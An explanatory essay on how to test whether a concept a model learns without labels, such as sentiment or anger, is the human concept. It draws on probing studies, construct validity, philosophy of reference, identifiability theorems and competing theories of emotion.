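# How to tell whether a concept a model learned without labels is the human concept

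## Learning concepts without labels, and why emotion is the test case

A machine-learning model can learn regularities that nobody labeled for it. For example, a network trained only to predict the next piece of a text may develop an internal quantity that rises when the text is angry or falls when a statement is untrue. People who find such a quantity tend to say that the network has learned the concept of anger or truth. To check that claim, we have to distinguish a feature that matches the human concept from one that only coincides with it on the examples tested.

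The "sentiment neuron" is an early case of a concept learned without labels, and researchers have since analysed it in some detail. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent neural network on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. In this network, the summary consisted of 4,096 numbers, or units. The network was trained only to predict the next byte, which in English is nearly always the next character. It was given no labels showing which reviews were favourable, yet one of the units tracked the tone of the text. OpenAI's post about the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), shows this unit's value changing sharply at words like "best" or "horrendous" and shifting again when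 a sentence ends.

On IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, a single cut-off on that one unit sorted 92.30% of the test reviews correctly. A classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, and a strong earlier system trained on labelled reviews reached 91.87%. Radford and colleagues then had the network generate text with the unit fixed at its positive or negative extreme, and it wrote glowing reviews or complaints accordingly. (The complaints sometimes contained a cheerful sentence, possibly because the Amazon data has over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.) The generation test matters because accuracy alone would not show whether the network itself uses the unit.

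It is less clear whether the unit encodes sentiment or something narrower about reviews. The network did best on text resembling its training data. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy stopped improving after a handful of labelled examples, and a simple classifier that counted common word sequences did slightly better, at 95.64% against 95.22%. Radford and colleagues suspected that hospitality, location and atmosphere matter in Yelp reviews but rarely come up in product reviews. On a dataset of opinion expressions, the network scored 88.5% and a supervised system scored 93.3%. These figures are for all the units together, so they are only indirect evidence about the single unit, but that unit can hardly encode anything broader than the whole network does.

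In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment neuron and retrained the classifier on the remaining units. Accuracy on a set of short film-review sentences went from 91.76% to 91.87%, a negligible change, and on IMDB it fell by half a point. A random draw of 100 units beat the sentiment neuron alone more often than not. So the network spreads information about sentiment across many units, and the sentiment neuron is a convenient place to read it. This counts against the idea that the concept is located in one neuron, but it doesn't change what that neuron means.

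Donnelly and Roegiest's other experiment is more damaging. They appended the word "Wonderful" to every test sentence, and the accuracy of a classifier using the network's final state dropped from 91.8% to 52.2%, roughly chance. Long reviews needed about ten extra words for the same effect. The test used the whole final state, so it doesn't show that the single unit fails this way, but it fits the original paper's description of the unit as an estimate of *local* sentiment. A plausible reading is that the network keeps a running estimate of how favourable the current stretch of a review is. That estimate would help it predict the next character, and over a typical product review it agrees with what a person would call the sentiment. It would fail on sentences where a human reader has to work out whether something is praise, such as one describing a film as what you would get from putting Orwell,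 Kafka and George Lucas in a blender, and the classifiers did get sentences of this kind wrong.

### Labels in the training, labels in the search

In supervised learning, people label each example ("angry" for a photograph, "positive" for a review), and training adjusts the model until it reproduces the labels. Unsupervised learning looks for structure in the data without using labels. Predicting one part of the data from another, as the review network did, is often called self-supervised learning, but it is also unsupervised in the broad sense because it needs no labels.

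Either kind of training leaves the model with representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode information about its input. The review network's representation of a text is the list of 4,096 numbers it has computed after the last character. These numbers are unlabeled, so researchers use probes to read properties out of them. A probe is a simple classifier, or just a direction in the space of those numbers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure formally. A trained model *f* has activity *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* at layer *l* when its input is *x*. Researchers collect a second dataset in which people have marked the property of interest *z*, then train a classifier *g* to predict *z* from *f<sub>l</sub>(x)*. If *g* does well on new examples, the representation contains information about *z*.

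Researchers found the sentiment neuron using a second dataset, which had labels. When people say a model discovered sentiment by itself, they could mean that the model was trained without sentiment labels or that researchers found the concept in the model without them, and the two are often confused. Only the first is true of the sentiment neuron. According to OpenAI's post, the team was fitting a classifier to labelled reviews, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, and noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units. They then looked more closely at those units and found the sentiment neuron.

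A search with labels can mislead, because the labels may supply the concept that the researcher then credits to the model. Belinkov reports that probes extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, and describes a control by Hewitt and Liang for the worry that the probe is doing the learning. They shuffle the labels, train the probe again, and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

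A probe that scores high on both has memorised its examples. By this standard, simple linear probes tend to do well and more flexible ones badly. Memorisation is less of a worry in the sentiment case, because the review network's representation needed only eleven labelled examples to match one supervised system that had used 6,920. Eleven examples can hardly teach a model what sentiment is, so they must have picked out something the network already represented. Whether that was sentiment is still open, since labels pick out whatever best predicts them, and a feature for "this customer would buy it again" might do that as well as sentiment would.

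Researchers can search for a concept without labels. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used five methods to look for a direction corresponding to sentiment in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. One was an ordinary labelled probe, and another was k-means clustering, which splits the data into two groups by similarity alone and takes the line between their centres as the direction. The two directions were close, with a cosine similarity of 0.79 (1 would mean identical, and a random direction scored about 0.02). In a second model, Pythia, they swapped the activity along each direction between positive and negative film-review phrases. This flipped the model's classification in about 15% of cases with the clustering direction and 17% with the labelled probe, compared with 54% for a direction fitted with labels to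 change the output as much as possible.

The clustering used no explicit labels, but the researchers had chosen the material by hand: adjectives such as "incredible" and "horrible", all clearly positive or clearly negative, in the same template sentence about a film. Clustering will find sentiment in data where sentiment is the main thing that varies, so the selection had already introduced labels. The same holds for the "emotion vectors" in recent language models, which van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, derived from stories written to order for 171 named emotions. A search free of human concepts would have to start from unselected text, and somebody would still have to name the result.

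Such a direction may capture only part of the human concept. For *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote good and bad outcomes for 221 invented events, each in several tones and for several audiences. In three families of open models (Llama, Mistral and Gemma), they found a shared sentiment direction that generalized to new events. It accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference between the model's representations of the good and bad versions. Some of the remainder is surely due to incidental wording, but part of it varied systematically with tone and audience, so "positive, said formally" and "positive, said to a child" are not quite the same change inside the model. Calling the shared direction "the model's concept of sentiment" therefore means choosing to leave this variation out of the concept.

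### From sentiment to emotion

Sentiment has two poles and a fairly loose definition. Emotion is richer, and engineers have been trying to get computers to recognise it for about thirty years. Rosalind Picard, an electrical engineer at the MIT Media Lab, named the field affective computing. She circulated a technical note under that title and renamed her research group to match in August 1995. *Affective Computing* (Picard, 1997) defined the field as "computing that relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions", which covers recognising emotion, expressing it and, more controversially, giving machines something like it. Picard wrote that nobody knew the answers to basic questions such as what emotions are or what causes them, and she used only as much theory as the engineering required.

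The engineering has since changed greatly. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) reviews 167 studies and describes the move from hand-designed image measurements to networks that learn their own, and then to general-purpose models that take images and text together and can describe a face in words. Its listed uses include driver monitoring, pain assessment and lie detection. For voice, researchers now test language models that accept audio, as in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026). *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (2025) surveys systems that combine text, vision and audio.

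All this activity has produced a large stock of labelled data that people have had time to criticise, which is what a test case needs most. The labels usually come from annotators who look at a face or read a short text. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) instead uses 251 different emotions that the writers themselves disclosed, in passages averaging 259 words, compared with typical averages of 10 to 36 in earlier text collections. An evaluator can therefore check whether a feature matches the annotators' labels but not the writers' own, or the reverse, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

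Emotion also shows up outside the labels, in what people report feeling, how their bodies react, and how they behave. Picard (2010), in a retrospective essay also titled *Affective Computing*, describes a young autistic woman, Jodie, who wore a wristband measuring skin conductance, a sensitive sign of activity in the part of the nervous system that readies the body for action. Upset that an event was starting late, she began to pace, and a friend told her it wasn't helping. She thought it was helping but wasn't sure, and she stopped. The recording later showed that her skin conductance fell while she paced and rose during the repetitive movements she turned to afterwards. Her word hadn't persuaded her friend, but he dropped his objection when he saw the data.

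Picard concludes that objective measurements carry more weight than self-report, and she has a low opinion of emotion questionnaires. *Fluent but Unfeeling* treats self-report as a cornerstone of research on felt emotion. Both have a point. Jodie's conductance peaked highest while she gave her presentation, but it doesn't show whether she felt fear or exhilaration, so somebody has to ask her. Each source is fallible, but they tend to fail for different reasons, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than agreement among three sets of annotators looking at the same photograph. For truth and fairness, there is less independent evidence of this kind.

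Psychologists also disagree on whether anger and fear are evolved kinds, each with its own expression, or groupings that people make by applying learned concepts to varied bodily states and situations. This dispute makes emotion a harder test case, but a method that works only where everyone already agrees on the concept would be of little use for the concepts people most want to check.

### Constructs and construct validity

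Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone looked inside a neural network, because they can't directly observe properties like anxiety and intelligence either. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such a property a construct, defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the intended construct, and it comes into question whenever no existing measure is good enough to define that construct. The paper gives the example of a test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation shows that X is related to sweating, but it doesn't establish that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might measure academic ambition instead. However, X also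 correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45), with how badly people think under painful electric shocks (0.55) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), and hardly at all with social class or career aims. We would expect this whole pattern if X measured proneness to anxiety, but not if it measured academic ambition.

By this standard, the 92.30% on IMDB is like the correlation with sweaty palms. It shows that the unit predicts certain labels, but not that the unit represents sentiment. Consistent labelling wouldn't show that either, because raters can agree perfectly on labels that measure something else. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examines a widely used set of Reddit comments with emotion labels. It finds proper reporting of how far the raters agreed, but no test of whether the labels are distinct from topic, style or length, and no check against anything in the outside world.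 *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares probes that respond to emotion words to a depression screener that catches only patients who say "I am depressed". The screener has no validity, however reliably it catches those patients, and the probes may have the same problem.

This problem is more serious for systems meant to act on human values. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", so a model that is supposed to weigh fairness or harm will use whatever stand-in for those concepts its training produced. The stand-in may match human judgement on every test example and still differ from it when the system acts in situations nobody thought to test.

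## Deciding what would count as the same concept

Someone who asks whether a feature in a model is the human concept of anger could mean at least four things. The feature might pick out the same cases of anger that people do. It might refer to the same thing in the world. It might be related to the model's other features as anger is related to other emotions, close to irritation and far from contentment. Or it might play the same role in prediction and action. A person who thinks a colleague is angry expects a raised voice, looks for a cause and perhaps apologises, and the feature could affect the model's predictions and actions in a matching way. A feature can meet one of these standards and fail another, so an evaluator has to know which one a given method tests.

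### The same verdicts

Agreement on cases is the easiest standard to test, and the sentiment neuron's accuracy on film reviews measures this kind of agreement. But any finite set of verdicts fits more than one concept. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined before *t* is both green and grue, so these observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses disagree about every emerald first examined later.

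For a model, the edge of the test set corresponds to *t*. The property "favourable if the review is ordinary, and otherwise ending in a favourable word" matches sentiment on every ordinary review. The review network failed on sentences with "Wonderful" added, which suggests that it had learned something like this property.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss grue as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. Let "bleen" cover things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, and would find our word the artificial one. Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in none, and he thought this record entitles them to keep using "green". Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein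 Paradox*, remarks that philosophers have paid this solution surprisingly little attention. Even if entrenchment justifies how people generalise, it gives only limited reassurance that a model will generalise the same way. A network may pick up some of our habits from human text, but its architecture and training also affect which patterns it extends to new cases, and these needn't favour the words we find natural.

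Still, an evaluator can test any particular grue-like rival with cases beyond the point where it diverges from the intended concept, as the "Wonderful" experiment did. Nobody can rule out all such rivals at once, so the practical approach is to choose test cases that distinguish the intended concept from the rivals one has reason to expect.

W. V. Quine described rivals that even this does not seem to rule out. A linguist is learning an unknown language, a rabbit runs past, and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" might instead apply to brief stages of a rabbit's life, or to parts still attached to a rabbit. Those stages and parts are present whenever a rabbit is, so a speaker would assent to "Gavagai" on exactly the same occasions whichever it meant. In the passage from *Word and Object* (1960) reproduced in Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against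 the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*, Quine says that the linguist assumes the speaker is "enough like us" to have a short word for rabbits and none for their stages. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) presents this as the basis of Quine's conclusion that there is no fact of the matter about what such words refer to.

The main reply, which Gareth Evans developed in the 1970s, is that words combine with other words. Suppose the speakers have a word for "white", and a brown rabbit with one white foot goes by. If "gavagai" means attached rabbit part, "white gavagai" should be true of the foot, and speakers should assent to it. If they refuse, that counts in favour of "rabbit". Quine could answer that the linguist has also guessed at the translation of "white", and that a suitable change to it would make "attached rabbit part" fit the evidence again. This answer is consistent, but the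 rival translation becomes more contrived with each new word it has to accommodate.

Combination is a useful test for models too. A feature that responds to angry text might stand for an angry person, an angry episode or an angry way of writing, and in simple sentences like "He shouted at the waiter" all three occur together. A calm report of somebody else's rage includes the angry person and the angry episode but not the angry writing. An evaluator who tests only simple sentences won't learn which one the feature stands for.

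### The same thing referred to

Quine's linguist shared a world with the speaker. *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (Putnam, 1975) imagines speakers in different worlds. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is another compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like H<sub>2</sub>O and quenches thirst as well. In 1750 no chemist on either planet can tell the two apart. Oscar, on Earth, has a double on Twin Earth with the same thoughts, feelings and inner monologue. But Oscar's word "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O, while his double's refers to XYZ. So what goes on inside a speaker doesn't determine what the speaker's words refer to.

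(A human body is mostly water, so the doubles can't be quite identical. Another of Putnam's examples avoids this. On Twin Earth the pots are molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum", and only a metallurgist could tell them from ours.)

Putnam also pointed out that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because some people in his community could tell the trees apart.

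One objection to the water story is that XYZ would just be another kind of water, as heavy water turned out to be. Cohen (2008), in lecture notes on Putnam, answers that heavy water was already part of the water on Earth, at about one part in 6,500, whereas XYZ never was. A more important reply accepts the story but limits what follows from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, Jerry Fodor held that Oscar and his double share a "narrow" content, a function that takes an environment and returns what the thought is about there. On Earth the function returns H<sub>2</sub>O, and on Twin Earth it returns XYZ. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that such a function isn't content in any ordinary sense, because by itself it can't be true or false of anything. Still, narrow content is about the most that an evaluator could establish by inspecting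 a network's internals.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argues that which concept a person has can depend on how their community uses a word. He imagines a man who has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, most of them true, and comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body, the same sensations and the same history of words heard, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to ailments of the thigh. Burge argues that in this community the man has no beliefs about arthritis. His word means something broader, and what he tells his doctor may well be true.

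According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Crane replies that the man has the same concept in both communities because his dispositions are the same in both. The concept is the broad one, covering joints and thighs, and in the actual community he uses the wrong word for it. The difficulty for Crane is that the man accepts the correction and concludes that he was mistaken about his thigh, which suggests that he meant by "arthritis" whatever the doctors meant. Philosophers remain split, and Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority sided with Putnam and Burge.

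Whether the concept of an emotion works like "water" or like "arthritis" depends on what emotions are, which psychologists dispute. If anger is an evolved kind with its own mechanism, it resembles water, and a feature that tracks only scowls and raised voices could pick out something that merely looks like anger. If people make anger by applying learned concepts, it is closer to arthritis, and what a feature refers to would depend on whose usage the model learned in training. In either case, a researcher could not tell from the network's activity alone whether the feature is the human concept, and would also need to know what the feature responds to in the world and whose corrections count.

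### The same similarity structure

Researchers can measure similarity inside a model. For a list of items, such as forty emotion words, they ask people how alike each pair is, compute how close the model's representations of each pair are, and compare the two tables of numbers. This doesn't require knowing what each unit represents, so the method works for brains and networks of any design.

However, relations alone don't determine what a concept is about. Eight sounds ordered from quiet to loud can have the same pattern of similarities as eight cups of water ordered from cold to hot. Relations also don't determine which dimensions of the structure are the real ones, and psychologists who study emotion have argued about this for decades.

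Suppose two hidden quantities, *z* = (*z*<sub>1</sub>, *z*<sub>2</sub>), lie behind people's ratings of their mood. Let *z*<sub>1</sub> be valence (how pleasant the mood is) and *z*<sub>2</sub> be arousal (how activated the person is). Assume that *z* follows a standard two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, so that each quantity follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 and the two are independent. Each rating is a weighted sum of the two quantities plus noise:

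*x* = *Az* + noise

The matrix *A* holds the weights, with one row for each rating. Now let *R* be any rotation, and define new hidden quantities *z′* = *Rz* with new weights *A′* = *AR*<sup>T</sup>. Rotating and then rotating back changes nothing, which in symbols is *R*<sup>T</sup>*R* = *I*, so

*A′z′* = *AR*<sup>T</sup>*Rz* = *Az*

Both models therefore predict the same ratings for every person. The new quantities also follow a standard Gaussian, since their covariance is *RIR*<sup>T</sup> = *I*. So the two models give any possible dataset the same probability, and collecting more ratings can't favour either.

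A rotation of 45 degrees gives

*z′*<sub>1</sub> = (valence + arousal) / √2

*z′*<sub>2</sub> = (arousal − valence) / √2

The quantity *z′*<sub>1</sub> is high in people who feel good and activated, such as the enthusiastic, and *z′*<sub>2</sub> is high in people who feel bad and activated, such as the nervous. These are positive and negative activation, which the psychologists David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed in the 1980s, under the names positive and negative affect, as an alternative to valence and arousal. A rating of "excited" that equals 0.8 × valence + 0.6 × arousal also equals 0.99 × positive activation − 0.14 × negative activation, after rounding. Someone whose valence and arousal are both 1 gets a predicted rating of 1.4 either way.

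So a fit of this kind can't settle the dispute between the two schools. Comparing similarities can't settle it either, because a rotation leaves the distance between every pair of points unchanged. The same caution applies to reports of valence and arousal axes inside language models.

### What more data cannot decide

One might blame the Gaussian, which looks the same from every angle. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is much more general. A representation is "disentangled" if each of its components responds to only one of the true factors behind the data, as when one number encodes an object's colour and another its position. Their theorem concerns *d* > 1 independent factors *z* with density *p*(*z*) = ∏ *p*(*z<sub>i</sub>*). For any such factors there are infinitely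 many invertible functions *f* with two properties:

- *f*(*z*) has exactly the same distribution as *z*.
- Almost everywhere, ∂*f<sub>i</sub>*/∂*u<sub>j</sub>* ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j*, so a change in any one true factor changes every component of *f*(*z*).

The construction extends the rotation example by stretching or squeezing each factor separately until it follows a bell curve, rotating the results, and then reversing the first step. The scrambled factors have the same distribution as the originals, and a model that unscrambles them and generates data as before will produce exactly the same data. A learner that sees only the data can't tell which set of factors generated it, and a representation that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that infinite data would not help.

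The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real data may have structure that a well-chosen method could exploit, so Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models were well disentangled, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without the true labels. Similarly, a model trained without labels may have learned the right factors, but an evaluator has nothing in the data to show which factors are right.

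Each positive result depends on an added assumption. One from 1994 assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent factors that don't follow bell curves. Rotating such factors makes them dependent. For example, if points spread evenly over a square are rotated by 45 degrees, a point far to the right must lie near the middle in height. A learner can therefore recover the factors, apart from their order and scale. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because scrambling such factors without changing their distribution takes a nonlinear function, which the linear assumption rules out.

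Later work by Aapo Hyvärinen, Ilyes Khemakhem and others allows curved mixtures but requires the learner to observe something extra, such as the time or setting of each example. The factors must be independent within each setting, and their distributions must change enough between settings. Suppose people fill in the same mood questionnaire with and without coffee, and coffee raises the variance of arousal from 1 to 4 but doesn't affect valence. Without coffee, valence and arousal are uncorrelated, and so are positive and negative activation. With coffee, valence and arousal remain uncorrelated, but positive and negative activation have a correlation of 0.6, since each has variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5. If the true factors must be independent in both settings, only valence and arousal qualify.

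That the true factors vary independently is an assumption about psychology. A defender of positive and negative activation could say that both are real systems and that coffee happens to drive them together. The later results are still a considerable gain, because they replace a hopeless question with one that people can argue about. Even if the factors do vary independently, the learner recovers them without names and in no particular order.

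### The same role in inference and action

People use concepts, so researchers can also test a feature's role by checking what follows inside the model when the feature is active and what changes when they alter it. Fixing the sentiment neuron high or low and watching the reviews change was a simple test of this kind. Role can even include some of the dependence on surroundings that Putnam described. Block has proposed a "long-arm" version of role that includes a person's dealings with the world, so that Oscar's concept involves drinking H<sub>2</sub>O and his double's involves drinking XYZ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

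The difficulty is that a feature can play its role perfectly in one task and still be the wrong concept. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut. They study systems in which a neural network reads concepts from an image and a fixed rule then computes the answer from them. In one example, the network looks at two handwritten digits, one at a time, and the rule adds them. The network learns only from the sums; nobody tells it which digit is which. Suppose there are two training examples:

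- An image of 4 and 5, with the answer 9.
- An image of 3 and 2, with the answer 5.

The network could read every digit correctly, but it could also read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 and still get the training sums right. It would read 4 + 5 as 3 + 6, which is still 9, and 3 + 2 as 1 + 4, which is still 5, so nothing in training would favour the correct reading. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so sixty assignments fit the training data, and only one is correct. Given a 2 and a 5, a network that learned this wrong assignment would answer 10 instead of 7.

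In this case more examples would help. A pair of twos with the answer 4, for instance, forces the network to read 2 correctly. In other tasks, even complete data don't determine which concepts the network learns. Suppose a driving system must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that systematically confuses pedestrians with red lights still stops correctly for every combination of the two. Marconato and colleagues point out that if engineers then reuse this network in an ambulance, with a rule that permits crossing red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives on when there are people in the road.

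The number of shortcuts depends on the rule and on how the network reads its input. Suppose the input is two binary digits, the rule reports whether they differ, and training includes all four combinations. Since 00 and 11 both give "same", the network can read each of them as either one, which makes four possibilities. The pairs 01 and 10 allow another four. Together they give sixteen ways to answer every question correctly, and fifteen of these are shortcuts that use wrong concepts. If the network has to read each digit separately and in the same way, the only shortcut left is to swap 0 and 1 throughout. Marconato and colleagues also present a theorem for cases where the input fully determines the concepts, the concepts determine the answer, and hedging between readings gives no advantage under the rule. In these cases, if the count of shortcuts is zero, any network that fits the answers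 perfectly has the right concepts.

Large language models don't have a fixed rule of this kind, and it is not yet known whether the theory applies to them. Marconato and colleagues think it plausible that very broad training rules out many shortcuts, because there are fewer ways for a feature to be wrong and still work across thousands of tasks. They add that models trained on images and text can still fail to identify some basic visual concepts.

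### When relabelling is enough

If a network has learned its concepts under the wrong names, renaming them may be enough. This works for the shortcut above, where the network reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6. Because those are four different symbols, a few labelled images are enough to show which digit each one stands for. After the renaming, the addition rule gets the true digits and gives correct answers on new pairs as well.

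Now suppose the network reads 4 and 5 correctly but reads 2 as 4 and 3 as 1. The training sums are right again, since 4 + 5 = 9 and 4 + 1 = 5. But images of 2 and images of 4 now produce the same symbol, so renaming the symbols can't separate them. A feature that doesn't distinguish anger from disgust would have the same problem, unless the network represents the difference somewhere else.

Renaming also fails when the concepts are mixed. Marconato and colleagues state the general condition that the learned concepts must match the true ones except for their order and a reversible recoding of each one separately. They consider this unlikely to happen by chance. Positive and negative activation don't meet this condition as stand-ins for valence and arousal, because each contains some of both. A researcher can still undo the rotation by fitting a probe to people's ratings of valence, but a probe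 fitted to ratings of positive activation would succeed just as well on the same representation. Either probe's success shows only that the representation contains the information. Which pair of axes the model itself uses is a question about role, and answering it requires an intervention.

| Standard | What it can miss | Kind of test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdicts on cases | Rivals that differ only outside the test set, or only when concepts combine | Accuracy on new kinds of case, chosen to separate the concept from likely rivals |
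| Same thing referred to | Nothing in principle, but the model's internals can't establish it alone | Evidence from outside the labels, such as self-report, physiology and behaviour; checking whose usage the model follows |
| Same similarity structure | Which axes are basic, and what the structure is about | Comparing human and model similarities over many items, in several settings |
| Same role in inference and action | Wrong concepts that happen to serve the task at hand | Altering the feature and observing the effects; reusing it in a task with different rules |

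## Deciding which human concept the model should match

An evaluator has to decide what the human concept of anger covers before checking whether a feature matches it. Suppose a man has been coldly polite to a colleague for a week because she got the promotion he wanted. His face shows little, and his pulse may be normal. Whether a feature for anger should respond to a description of him depends on whether anger is an evolved bodily reaction, a judgement that somebody else is to blame, or whatever a community of speakers calls "anger". Psychologists have defended versions of all three views.

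### What the theories expect of anger

Psychologists call the evolved-kinds view basic emotion theory. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions* (1992), Paul Ekman treats each emotion as a family of related states. He and his colleague Wallace Friesen had described more than 60 facial expressions of anger. In all of them, the brows come down and together, the upper eyelids rise and the lips tighten. Other movements, such as opening the lips in a square shape, appear in only some. Ekman calls the shared core the theme and suggests that it is largely a product of evolution. The variations reflect temperament, learning and the occasion, including whether the person is holding the anger back. The Paul Ekman Group's website lists resentment, indignation and vengeance as forms of anger.

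Ekman also argues that emotions evolved to prepare people quickly for recurring problems such as danger and loss. He lists nine characteristics of basic emotions, including a distinctive physiology, presence in other primates, quick onset and brief duration. By these criteria, the man who missed the promotion has a mood or an attitude, perhaps with flashes of anger, rather than a week of anger. Ekman's account allows anger to vary a good deal, but it predicts that every instance has the same core and that the boundaries between emotion families are sharp. He called it a research agenda more than a theory, and acknowledged that nobody had yet done the cross-cultural work needed to separate each family's core from its variations.

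Constructionists, who hold that people make emotions with learned concepts, doubt that there is a core to find. In *Context Reconsidered* (2022), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes a photograph of Serena Williams just after she beat her sister at the 2008 US Open. Her eyes are pinched tight and her mouth is wide open, and without the context she looks terrified. Barrett argues that the face has no emotional meaning apart from the other signals around it. Some people laugh in anger, and anthropologists in Bali recorded people falling asleep in fear. She thinks emotions are real, but that a category such as anger is a population of instances that vary with situation and culture instead of clustering around a template.

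James Russell takes a related view in *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* (2015). An episode that people call anger consists of changes in body, thought, behaviour and feeling, and he regards none of these as necessary or sufficient. He suspects that we package emotions much as ancient astronomers grouped unrelated stars into constellations. But he thinks people everywhere perceive valence and arousal in one another, which he calls minimal universality. A typical young three-year-old uses one word, usually "angry", for the standard faces of fear, anger, sadness and disgust, and learns the finer categories later. Russell had expected the face alone to determine whether an observer sees a feeling as pleasant, but he reports that context overrode the face even there.

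Appraisal theorists, of whom Klaus Scherer is the best known, start from how a person evaluates an event: whether it is new, whether it helps or hinders the person's goals, who caused it, and whether the person can do anything about it. Anger typically follows when somebody else has blocked a goal and the person feels able to respond. Scherer ties facial movements to these separate evaluations, so a lowered brow may mean only that the person sees an obstacle. Russell cites Andrew Ortony and Terence Turner's observation that people often frown when they are merely puzzled. Appraisal theory predicts that cases of anger should differ as the evaluations differ, and that neighbouring emotions should share some of their parts. The man who missed the promotion blames somebody but can't do much about it, which would explain why his anger looks so unlike a driver's.

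Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner propose a space with many more dimensions than Russell's two. They asked people to rate thousands of faces, voices and video clips and, in a passage Barrett quotes, distinguish upwards of 25 varieties of emotional experience, each with its own causes and expressions. Gradients connect these varieties, so an expression can lie partway between fear and awe. They therefore expect peaks with slopes between them, whereas Ekman expects clean boundaries and Barrett expects no stable peaks. Barrett objects that Cowen and Keltner gathered their material with emotion categories in mind, and that people can infer a prototype from examples chosen around it. Cowen and Keltner say they chose images for authenticity and diversity, not resemblance to prototypes. Barrett's explanation is plausible, but she hasn't shown that it accounts for their results, which include machine-learning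 studies across many countries.

### Matching faces to stories

By the mid-1960s researchers were showing photographs of posed faces to people in different countries and asking them to choose an emotion word from a short list. *Facial Expressions* (Ekman, 1999) combines the results from 21 literate countries. A majority chose the expected word for happiness, sadness and disgust in all 21, for surprise in 20, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18. But these people could all have learned the expressions from one another or from films. So in 1967 Ekman went to Papua New Guinea to study the South Fore, most of whom had met few or no outsiders and had never seen a photograph or a film.

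The Fore had no written language, and a list of words is hard to remember, so Ekman's translator read out a short story and asked the person to point to the face that fitted it. Ekman based the stories' themes on what Fore people suggested when they saw the photographs. A textbook chapter, *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, reproduces the stories and the results that Ekman and Friesen published in 1971. In the sadness story, a person's child or mother has died and the person feels very sad. In the fear story, somebody is alone in a house without a knife, axe or bow, looking at a wild pig that won't leave the doorway. Adults chose among three faces, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

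| Story | Fore adults choosing the expected face, depending on the other two faces |
|---|---|
| Happiness | 86–100% |
| Anger | 82–87% |
| Sadness | 69–87% |
| Disgust | 77–89% |
| Surprise | 65–71% |
| Fear, with no surprised face on offer | 64–87% |
| Fear, with a surprised face on offer | 28–52% |

Children, who chose between two faces, did at least as well, getting 76% to 100% correct. Ekman also filmed Fore people acting out the stories, and Americans who watched the films could identify the emotions, though they too couldn't tell fear from surprise. In *Cross-Cultural Communication Through Nonverbal Behavior*, a report to the US military agency that had paid for the research, Ekman (1972) said his team had "conclusively settled" whether expressions are universal.

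The results show that the anthropologist Ray Birdwhistell was at least partly wrong. He had argued that facial expressions are learned and patterned like a language, with probably no universal symbols of emotion. If that were the whole truth, people who had never encountered the convention should have pointed more or less at random.

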